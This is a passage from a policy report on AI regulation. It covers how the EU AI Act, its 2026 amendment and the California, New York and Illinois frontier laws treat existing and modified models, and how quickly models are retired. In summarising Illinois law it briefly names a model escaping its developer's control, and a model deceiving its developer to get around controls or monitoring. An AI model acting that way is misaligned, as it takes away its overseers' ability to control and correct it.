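The same law can appear in several rows, because lawmakers decide separately for each duty.

A late start date that applies to all models doesn't exempt existing ones. In Illinois, for example, developers don't need a safety plan until 2028 for either new or existing models. A late start can still create an exemption if the cut-off date moves with it, as happened in Europe in 2026.

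### Europe's rules for older systems

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. It has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a trained network that can do many tasks. A system is the product people use, such as the chatbot itself or a program that ranks job applicants.

The Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, lending or policing. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and have the system assessed for compliance with the rules.

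Article 111, which now has four paragraphs, covers systems and models that reached the market before the rules began. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, shows the original and amended wording together on its page *Article 111*.

Paragraph 1 covers AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those on borders, visas and asylum. Components that reach the market before 2 August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030. Even before that deadline, officials must take the Act's requirements into account whenever they evaluate one of these databases.

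Paragraph 2 covers all other high-risk systems. If a system reached the market before the cut-off date, the rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that sold hiring software to private employers in 2024 can therefore keep supplying it without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly.

Systems intended for public authorities get a grace period instead. Their providers and the authorities that use them must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. If the same company had sold its software to a city council for hiring council staff, that version would be exempt only until that date.

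The exemption does not cover practices that the Act bans. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. An app made for that purpose is illegal even if it launched in 2022. A provider whose system was made for something else breaks the ban only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

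### How the 2026 amendment moved the cut-off date

Paragraph 2 originally exempted high-risk systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties. Its preamble explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, as were the national bodies that supervise the rules, and that compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

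The amendment also replaced the fixed cut-off date in paragraph 2 with "the date of application of Chapter III", the part of the Act that contains the high-risk rules. The official text, reprinted as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives Chapter III two main starting dates, one for each type of high-risk system, so each type appears to have its own cut-off.

| High-risk systems | Duties began, 2024 text | Duties begin, 2026 text | Cut-off, 2024 text | Cut-off, 2026 text |
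|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment moved the cut-off by sixteen months for sensitive uses and by two years for regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old cut-off.

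Under the amended text, an exam-marking program that launches in March 2027 counts as existing, and a version for private schools will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. If lawmakers had postponed the duties but kept the old cut-off, the program would have counted as new, and its maker would have had to comply from 2 December 2027. The sixteen-month delay applies to everyone, but systems launched during it also get an open-ended exemption.

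Solicitor General Davis's method from 1915 also works here. Moving the date changes the treatment of systems that launch between August 2026 and the new cut-offs, which have only their timing in common. The delay has an ordinary reason, since a company cannot easily prove that it meets unfinished standards, and nothing suggests that this is a pretext. But unfinished standards only explain why the duties should start later, not why a system launched in March 2027 should still be exempt in 2035. Lawmakers could have given such systems a deadline, as they did for public authorities.

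Lawmakers kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities, so the grace period became shorter. It was originally four years from the cut-off, and is now two years and eight months for sensitive uses and two years for regulated products.

The preamble to the amendment also gives a generous account of what counts as an existing system. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit before the cut-off, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design does not change. A manufacturer that sells one AI-equipped scanner in July 2028 could sell thousands of identical ones in the 2030s. Preambles to EU laws guide interpretation and do not bind courts, but a company could reasonably rely on this one.

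This resembles the inherited exemption for American hip implants, but it is narrower because the design must stay the same. An exempt scanner must also still meet the EU's medical device rules. But the exemption protects future sales as well as the products people already depend on. It gives a company with a nearly finished product a reason to launch before the cut-off and then to avoid improving the design.

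### The deadline for general-purpose models

The most important provision for frontier models is Article 111(3). It requires developers of general-purpose models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 to comply with the Act by 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but did not change this one.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules defines a model as reaching the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or an interface for other software. A model that launched in the United States in July 2025 and in the EU that September therefore counts as new and gets no grace period.

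All developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, but developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the last two duties.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must do more. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must then:

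- evaluate the model with standardised methods and current tools, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The EU's evaluation rule covers existing models once the grace period ends. Suppose a company released one model in June 2025 and another in September 2025, each trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The September model had to meet the evaluation duty from its release. The June model can stay on the market without an EU-mandated evaluation until August 2027, though its developer may well have tested it voluntarily. After that date, the same duties apply to both.

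The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. In early December, providers of older models still had almost eight months to comply.

The open-source exceptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a powerful open-weight model from 2024 must still evaluate it by the deadline. Users and governments could learn from the evaluation what the model can do, but the developer could not recall or fix the copies people have already downloaded.

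### When nobody can reconstruct the training data

Some duties concern how a developer built a model, and the records for an older model may no longer exist. The public summary of training content is the clearest example. The Commission's mandatory template requires the names of the web crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10 per cent of the websites the developer used. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower. A company that trained a model in 2022, before the template existed, may not have kept these records.

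The European Commission still requires developers of older models to publish a summary. In its *General FAQ* on the template, it tells them to make their best efforts to find the information. If information is unavailable or would be a disproportionate burden to retrieve, the developer must state and justify the gap in the summary. A company that publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

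Copyright raises a harder problem, because a developer may have trained on material that its new policy would exclude. Removing the material would mean training the model again, or "unlearning", which tries to erase the influence of particular data from a finished model. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, developers of older models need not do either in three situations:

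- they cannot undo what they did in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is not available;
- retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden.

They must disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and training summary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version is clearer about which obligations apply to older models.

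The guidelines show how the Commission plans to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A copyright holder could still argue in court that the Act requires more. The developer also decides first what counts as a disproportionate burden, and outsiders may find that decision hard to check without the missing records.

This concession does not cover the duty to evaluate models. A developer that has lost its list of websites cannot describe its training data, but the finished model can still be tested. Testers need the model and a way to run it, and the developer still has both if people are using the model. The Commission's lists of evaluation duties contain no exception for models with incomplete training records.

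### A grace period that has just ended

The 2026 amendment added paragraph 4, on a duty to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial. Systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the preamble, the four months were meant to give providers time to adapt without disrupting the market.

An image generator that launched in 2023 must therefore mark its output now, just like one that launched in September 2026. A maker can usually add these marks without retraining the model, which may be why lawmakers thought four months was enough. The grace periods in Article 111 range from those four months to the nearly three and a half years that paragraph 1 allows for the EU's databases.

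### How three American states divide the duties

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market.

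The three laws have much the same structure. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, and calls the result a de facto national standard.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property. It lists dangers including help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

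None of the three laws has a general clause for models that existed before it took effect. Whether a duty covers an existing model depends on what triggers the duty.

| Duty | Trigger | Does it cover an unmodified existing model? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan ("frontier AI framework") | Being a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Public transparency report | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | No |
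| Incident report | A serious incident with any frontier model | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit (Illinois only) | Being a large frontier developer | Yes, through the safety plan |
| Disclosure statement (Illinois) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Yes |

### Duties that come with a release

The duty to publish a transparency report comes closest to a requirement to disclose safety test results. In Illinois, a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

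A developer must publish the report before or at the time of "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version". IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same trigger for New York, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes a similar one for California. Because the duty applies at release, a model that was already available when the law took effect needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it, although nobody wrote this as an exemption.

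Suppose a company released Model A in November 2025 and Model B in March 2026, and still offers both. California required the company to publish a report on Model B. It never has to publish one on Model A as long as it leaves that model unchanged, even if Model A is more dangerous.

The later state laws widen this gap only slightly. A model released in California in mid-2026 predates New York's law, but its report is already on the developer's website, where New Yorkers can read it. For a company that operates in all three states, the models without a mandatory report are mostly those released before 1 January 2026 and not substantially modified since. That group will shrink as developers retire old models. Some of these models will also have voluntary reports, since large developers often publish a safety document, called a system card, with a major release.

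Developers have some control over how long the exemption lasts. In New York, a large developer's own safety plan must explain how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has the same requirement.

### Duties that cover the whole company

By contrast, California's safety plan requirement has no exception for older models. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) adds that the developer must review it at least once a year. In the example above, the company's plan has had to cover both Model A and Model B since the beginning of 2026.

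The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities and how it reduces the risks. But the laws do not require the company to test existing models by any date. In Illinois, the company must describe how it reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" or to use it extensively inside the company, but it has already made that decision for Model A.

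Whether Model A gets a new test therefore depends on what the company wrote. One company might promise to test every model in service twice a year and another only before a release, and both could comply with the law. The promise is binding because Illinois can penalize a large developer up to a million dollars for not following its own plan, and up to three million for later violations.

This is weaker than the European rule, which will require an evaluation of every older model above its threshold. But it still gives a state some legal authority over existing models, which a law covering only new releases would not.

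Illinois also requires yearly audits by an independent third party, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, including following its safety plan. If the plan requires retesting old models and the company has not done it, the auditor should find out. But the auditor does not have to test any model, so a company whose plan requires little for old models could still pass.

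Incident reporting rules also cover models of any age. A frontier developer in Illinois must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Developers file these reports after something has gone wrong, whereas evaluations are meant to find problems beforehand.

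### Does anyone need permission to keep a model running?

None of these laws requires developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Illinois comes closest to a licensing rule. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The word "operate" covers a company that released its model years ago and still runs it.

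The required statement gives only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people. It contains nothing about the model's safety, and the law does not require the model to pass any test before the company files. The company must renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changes or the model changes hands. The penalty for failing to file is 1,000 dollars a day, which is small for a company with revenue above 500 million dollars.

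Illinois makes yearly renewal a condition for staying in operation, for old and new models alike. If the legislature later added an evaluation to the renewal, existing models would already be covered. New York's law also covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, but it requires risk reports only for a new release or a substantial modification.

A federal law could weaken the Illinois rules for existing models. The state's emergency management agency must designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's own. To qualify, the federal rules must include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those in Illinois, and must be intended to address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. A developer that chooses the federal rules counts as complying with the Illinois law to the extent that it meets them.

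None of the conditions mentions existing models, so a federal law that exempted them could perhaps still qualify, and developers could then follow it instead of the Illinois rules. The agency might reject such a law as not substantially equivalent, but the statute leaves this unclear.

### A past date that brings models in

California's separate law on training data uses a past date for the opposite purpose to Louisiana's. According to the digest of SB 53 that CalMatters reprints, developers had to publish information by 1 January 2026 about the data behind any generative AI system, or substantial modification of one, released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians.

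The date is set four years back, so the new duty also applies to older systems. It covers nearly all of today's chatbots, since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Only systems from before 2022 are exempt, and they lose the exemption if their developers substantially modify them. Lawmakers can therefore use a cutoff date to cover existing models as easily as to exempt them.

### Exemption by threshold

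A law can also exempt existing models without mentioning their age. If it applies only above a training computation threshold that no current model has reached, every existing model is exempt, and lawmakers do not have to write or defend an explicit exemption.

The thresholds in force are lower than that, but they still exclude some models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the 10^26 threshold in Illinois. Its developer must evaluate it under EU law but has no obligations for it under the Illinois law, regardless of the model's age.

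Older models are more likely to fall below a fixed computation threshold, because developers have generally used more computation over time. An old model can still cross the threshold later, because Illinois counts the computation for later training along with the original run. If the developer of the model above added another 6 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which would make it a frontier model under the Illinois law.

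The EU's threshold is easier to adjust. The Commission can designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk. The Commission must also change the threshold when technology requires it. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 would remove the automatic presumption for every model between the two, including older ones that would otherwise face evaluation by August 2027. Such a change could exempt existing models as effectively as an amendment to Article 111, and it would be easier to overlook.

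## When does an existing model become a new one?

Whether a changed model counts as new depends mainly on who changed it and how much extra training they did. In the EU, a developer can keep changing its own general-purpose model without creating a new one, and an older model keeps its grace period through every update. An outside company normally creates a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The American states leave much of the decision to the developer. These rules suit changes that involve a lot of training, but a model can also gain abilities with little or no training.

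### How a released model changes

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. Some changes alter the weights, and others alter only the software around them.

| Change | Do the weights change? | Can abilities grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Yes | Yes, often in one area |
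| Distillation | The old model's stay the same, and a new model gets its own | The new model can approach the old one's abilities |
| Longer reasoning at run time | No | Yes |
| New tools and agent software | No | Yes |
| Silent update under the same name | Often | Yes, though they can also shrink |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as a retailer's customer emails. In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of an existing one.

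Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often solve harder problems when they are allowed more steps. A developer can raise the limit on steps without retraining the model. Agent software calls a model repeatedly so that the model can plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser. A model that could only explain how to book a flight can then book one, with the same weights.

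A company can also replace the model behind a product and keep the product's name. A customer who asks the same question in March and in April may get answers from two different models without knowing it.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank ways of customising a model by how much they change it, from rewriting the prompt at the low end to fine-tuning and distillation at the high end. The ranking doesn't measure how much capability each method adds. Agent software doesn't change the weights, so it would presumably rank low, but it may add more capability than training on customer emails.

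There may be no natural dividing line between an altered model and a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective way to choose one. They mention the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every part. A developer could likewise rewrite all the code that runs a model without changing its behaviour.

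One study proposes giving the old and new versions of a model the same tests and measuring how much their abilities or individual answers differ. An easier method is to use a proxy, such as the amount of computation or data that went into the change, but researchers would first have to show by experiment that the proxy predicts the change in behaviour. The study leaves lawmakers to set the threshold for counting a model as new.

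### The European test for high-risk systems

The AI Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, and uses the term for high-risk ones such as hiring software. To count, a change must happen after the system reaches the market and be one the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the high-risk rules. It must also either affect compliance with those rules or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then legally counts as new and needs a fresh assessment.

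A system that keeps learning while people use it does not become a new one as long as the provider set out the expected changes in advance and assessed them. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that providers can do this for the kind of model behind today's chatbots, because until developers see the new data, they generally cannot predict how further training will change the model.

The definition is hard to apply to systems that the Act exempts because of their age. A hiring program that launched before the high-risk rules began may never have had a conformity assessment, so there is no plan for judging whether a change was foreseeable. Article 111 ends the exemption when the design changes significantly, and regulators will probably interpret that condition in line with the defined term. They would then have to compare the changed program with an original that nobody had assessed.

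For hiring software, only changes made on or after 2 December 2027 can end the exemption. A company could completely rebuild its program in November 2027 and keep the exemption.

### What the CERRE paper found

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) looks at how the test would apply to ordinary updates. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include companies and regulators.

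CERRE discloses that the series the paper belongs to received "support and/or input" from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It says these members are not responsible for the contents and that the views are the author's own.

The paper describes a hypothetical retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then feeds it performance reviews, uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, those changes are probably a substantial modification. It is harder to judge whether the retailer has substantially modified the program if it only retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, or only lowers the score needed to make the shortlist.

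The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the program with a newer version that significantly changes the program's accuracy. The retailer's software would then rank people differently even though the retailer changed nothing. According to CERRE, whether the program counts as new depends on whether the vendor anticipated such a swap in its first assessment. That gives vendors a reason to write the first assessment broadly, so that fewer later changes fall outside it.

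A system can also start to behave differently although nobody has modified it. For example, a hospital might use one program to estimate the risk of surgery, a second that uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third that uses it to set alarm levels on the ward. The maker of the first program updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan the maker declared in advance, so it is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But the other two programs now receive risk scores different from those they were tested on, and may perform worse.

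The test does not carry over directly to general-purpose assistants, because they have no fixed purpose and no assessed starting point. If a provider adds tools and planning software, the assistant could take part in high-risk work that nobody chose to give it, such as screening job applicants. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission began consulting on draft guidelines for high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reads the draft as covering agents that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. Such an agent could face the high-risk rules, but the model inside it would not count as new.

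CERRE recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the definition, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. It also suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial one, weighing the benefit against the cost of checking. The first recommendation suits companies that update software constantly, including the named supporters. The periodic check would burden them, but it would address the weakness that let American power companies renew exempt boilers one repair at a time.

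### A third of the original computation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the main test for general-purpose models. A model's life begins with the large training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The grace period for models from before August 2025 covers that whole life. A developer can therefore keep training a model from June 2025 and release better versions until August 2027 before the duty to evaluate applies.

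According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's preliminary guidelines treated a modified model as distinct if its developer's own changes used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations, a third of the amount that would then have made a model general-purpose. Under the final version, according to Orrick, a developer's later work on its own model never creates a new one.

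The broad definition of a model favours developers during the grace period but works against them afterwards. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess the risks throughout the model's life, with fuller checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It cannot avoid these assessments by arguing that an update is too small to count.

A company that modifies someone else's model faces a different test. It becomes responsible for a new model if the change uses more than a third of the original's training computation. The European Commission expects a change of that size to significantly alter the model's abilities or risks in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. It describes the threshold as indicative and concedes that few modifications may currently reach it.

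Developers often keep their computation figures private. If the outside company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

A company that modifies a model enough for it to count as new usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the new one presumably does too, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the company must then notify the Commission and take on the evaluation duties.

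Before the guidelines came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) for a much simpler rule, under which every model based on an exempt one would share its exemption. It said it would be "farcical" for a minor change to trigger duties that did not yet apply to the whole original model. It added that a small company could hardly explain its changes to a model that had no regulatory documentation.

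The one-third threshold and the limit on duties address most of that, because minor changes now trigger no duties. But the Commission did not adopt the firm's rule for large changes. An outside company that made a large change to an existing model in 2026 apparently had to comply at once, although the original developer has until August 2027.

The threshold also seems to apply to each modification separately. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent of the original's computation, they would add 90 per cent in total, but none would be responsible for a new model.

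A small amount of training can greatly increase a model's risks if it covers a dangerous subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention fine-tuning that makes a model highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge, which may take far less than a third of the original computation. Hacker and Holweg would therefore combine a computation threshold with a check on whether the change introduces or increases risks. That would catch more of the dangerous changes, but a small company would find it harder to know in advance whether its modified model would count as new.

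Any threshold on training computation also ignores abilities that come from longer reasoning at run time. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could count these gains only by stretching the Act's wording on training computation quite far. He adds that the Act's general-purpose rules apply to models, although systems and agents may be replacing models as significant sources of risk.

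### The wording in the American states

Under the state laws, an existing model needs a public report only once its developer has "substantially modified" it. Because New York and Illinois let each developer define what counts as a substantial modification in its safety plan, two companies could make the same change and only one would have to publish a report.

The phrase is broad enough for a developer to count new tools or longer reasoning as well as training. The Illinois rule that later training counts towards the threshold decides only whether the law covers a model at all, so it does not help here.

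### One model in four versions

Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and released it in Europe and the United States in June 2025. In March 2026 it fine-tuned the model with another 6 × 10^24 operations, 2 per cent of the original amount. It then distilled the result into a smaller model, using 5 × 10^24 operations in all, and connected the smaller model to a web browser and agent software.

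The table shows which versions are exempt under each set of rules. The last column assumes that a vendor's exempt hiring program ran on the base model and switched to each later version after 2 December 2027, because earlier changes cannot end its exemption.

| Version | EU duty to evaluate the model | State duty to publish a report | EU high-risk rules for the hiring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exempt until August 2027 | Exempt | Exempt |
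| Fine-tuned model | Exempt until August 2027 | Depends on the developer's own criteria | Depends on how much the program's results change |
| Distilled model | Unclear | Probably outside the laws | Probably no longer exempt |
| Distilled model with agent tools | Unclear, as before the tools | Probably outside the laws | Probably no longer exempt |

The fine-tuned model stays exempt in Europe because its own developer made the change. Under the preliminary guidelines it would have been a distinct model, since the fine-tuning used about 2,000 times the proposed limit. An outside company that did the same fine-tuning would also have been exempt, because it would have used only 2 per cent of the original computation, far below the limit of a third. But if that company had been unable to estimate the original computation, its limit would have been 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The fine-tuning would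 have exceeded this, and the company would have had to evaluate the model immediately.

Distilled models are the hardest case. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends, and it chose a broad definition of a model for that reason. This suggests that a distilled model is a continuation of the larger model it came from. But if the developer gave the distilled model a large training run of its own, it looks like a new model.

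Classifying the small model as new is more lenient here than classifying it as a continuation. If it is a continuation, the developer must evaluate it by August 2027. If it is new, the developer must provide the basic documentation immediately, but the model used only 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines exclude the computation that trained the parent model from this total, although they include the computation used to generate private training data from it. Unless the Commission designated the small model as having systemic risk, the developer might never have to evaluate it, even if it could do nearly everything the large one could.

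If an outside company distilled the model, it would more clearly have made a new one, but the result would be the same. The small model is also far below the states' threshold of about 10^26 operations, so it probably falls outside their laws.

Adding the browser and agent software uses no training computation, so it cannot affect either threshold. The addition would matter for the hiring program, because CERRE counts external tools and agent software among the changes that can alter a system's risks. If the program began contacting and rejecting applicants without human involvement, its vendor would struggle to argue that the design had not changed significantly.

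### Lineal descendants

Virginia's grandfather clause for voting extended its exemption only to sons, while others covered all lineal descendants. Regulators of AI also have to decide whether a model's exemption extends to models derived from it, and how far. Simmons & Simmons' proposal would in effect have exempted every model descended from an exempt one.

An exemption's closing date matters more than the number of generations it covers. North Carolina's exemption covered all descendants but stopped admitting new people in 1908, while Oklahoma's had no closing date and could have continued for as long as there were descendants.

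Europe's grace period for general-purpose models is closer to North Carolina's rule. Updated versions also get the extra time, but it ends for all of them in August 2027. The states' reporting rules set no such deadline, so a model from 2025 could go without a report through years of updates, as long as its developer judged each one insubstantial. Exemptions for American medical devices passed down long chains of similar products in much the same way.

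The voting clauses used descent as a proxy for race. The literacy test was supposed to measure whether a man could read, and whether his grandfather could vote in 1866 was no evidence of that. By contrast, a lightly fine-tuned model has nearly the same weights as its parent, so a test of the parent is evidence about it. Regulators therefore have a reason to treat related models alike that Oklahoma did not have for related voters.

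A derived model's similarity to its parent is a reason to reuse the parent's test results, but an exempt parent may not have any. If nobody has tested the parent for a dangerous ability, close similarity means only that the derived model probably shares whatever risks the parent has. Changes such as fine-tuning on weapons knowledge or adding agent tools can also make the two models less similar than their shared origin suggests. A developer could check the similarity by running the same tests on both models, but that would require much of the evaluation that the exemption let it skip.

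## How much would an exemption for models in use leave untested?

On the day a new evaluation rule takes effect, an exemption for existing models covers everything people are using. How long the exempt models stay in use depends on their type. Hosted models, which run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, lose most of their market share within a year, and developers usually shut them down soon after. Open-weight models can stay in use for years because nobody can shut them down. "Untested" here means only that no law required an evaluation.

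### How an exemption fades

If a rule permanently exempts every existing model, and the exempt models' share of all use halves every h months, their share after t months is 2^(−t/h). If h is 6, exempt models account for 25 per cent of use after a year and about 6 per cent after two. If h is 24, they account for 71 per cent after a year and 50 per cent after two. Both values of h are illustrative, but retirement schedules and sales data can be used to estimate a real one.

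The formula assumes that customers who leave an exempt model move to one the rule covers. If updated versions inherit the exemption, customers may move from one exempt model to another, and the untested share may not fall.

### How long developers keep a model running

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, collected the published shutdown dates of 141 text models from four developers. The median service life was 16 months. OpenAI's models ran longest, at 18 months, followed by Anthropic's at 16, Mistral's at 11 and Google's at 10.

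The table gives examples, using dates from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software loses support, and from Google Cloud.

| Model | Released | Shutdown date | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
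| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |

These lifetimes are short compared with the two-year grace period the EU gives models from before 2 August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, every Claude model from before that date had been removed from the company's own platforms by 15 June 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down its last general-purpose text models from that period on 14 January 2027. For these models, the grace period will in effect be a permanent exemption, because they will be withdrawn before the duty to evaluate them begins.

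A model can remain in use, or return, after its developer shuts it down. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic keeps the parameters of its retired models and hopes to offer them to the public again. Under a permanent exemption, such a model could return in 2030 without a test. An updated version may also keep the EU's grace period after the original model is retired.

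California exempts unmodified models released before 1 January 2026 from safety reports, and the number of exempt models is shrinking in the same way. Of the hosted text models that OpenAI and Anthropic released before that date, only GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 have no announced shutdown date. The rest are due to be shut down by April 2027. Some of these models may be too small for the law to cover.

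### Customers leave before the shutdown

Zhang and colleagues also measured how fast customers leave a model. They used weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models and can switch between them by changing one line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its fourth week on sale. A year later it had about 4 per cent of its early share, close to the 5 per cent the formula gives for a 12-week half-life.

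Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. Developers typically announced a model's retirement after 11 months, when it had 2.5 per cent of its peak share left.

The rate of decline varied widely by use. The table applies the formula to some of the measured half-lives. The first row shows a share of revenue, and the others show shares of the text that models process for each use.

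| Use | Half-life in weeks | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | 12 | 5% |
| Programming | 9 | 2% |
| Legal | 22 | 19% |
| Role-play | 29 | 29% |
| Health | 38 | 39% |
| Translation | No decline | 100% |

Programming makes up about half of the marketplace's traffic, so it dominates the average. Customers moved on from older models much more slowly in health and legal work, where mistakes can do serious harm. The figures for health, role-play and translation may exaggerate how long models stay in use, because customers were still adopting new models for much of the first year.

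OpenRouter's customers are also the ones who can switch models most easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to switch more slowly because they must first check a new model against their own systems. Users of developers' own chatbots probably switch at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, since the developer usually changes the default model for everyone on release day.

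*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found small groups of early users who stayed with a model after newer ones came out. They seem to have adopted it when it first made a particular task possible.

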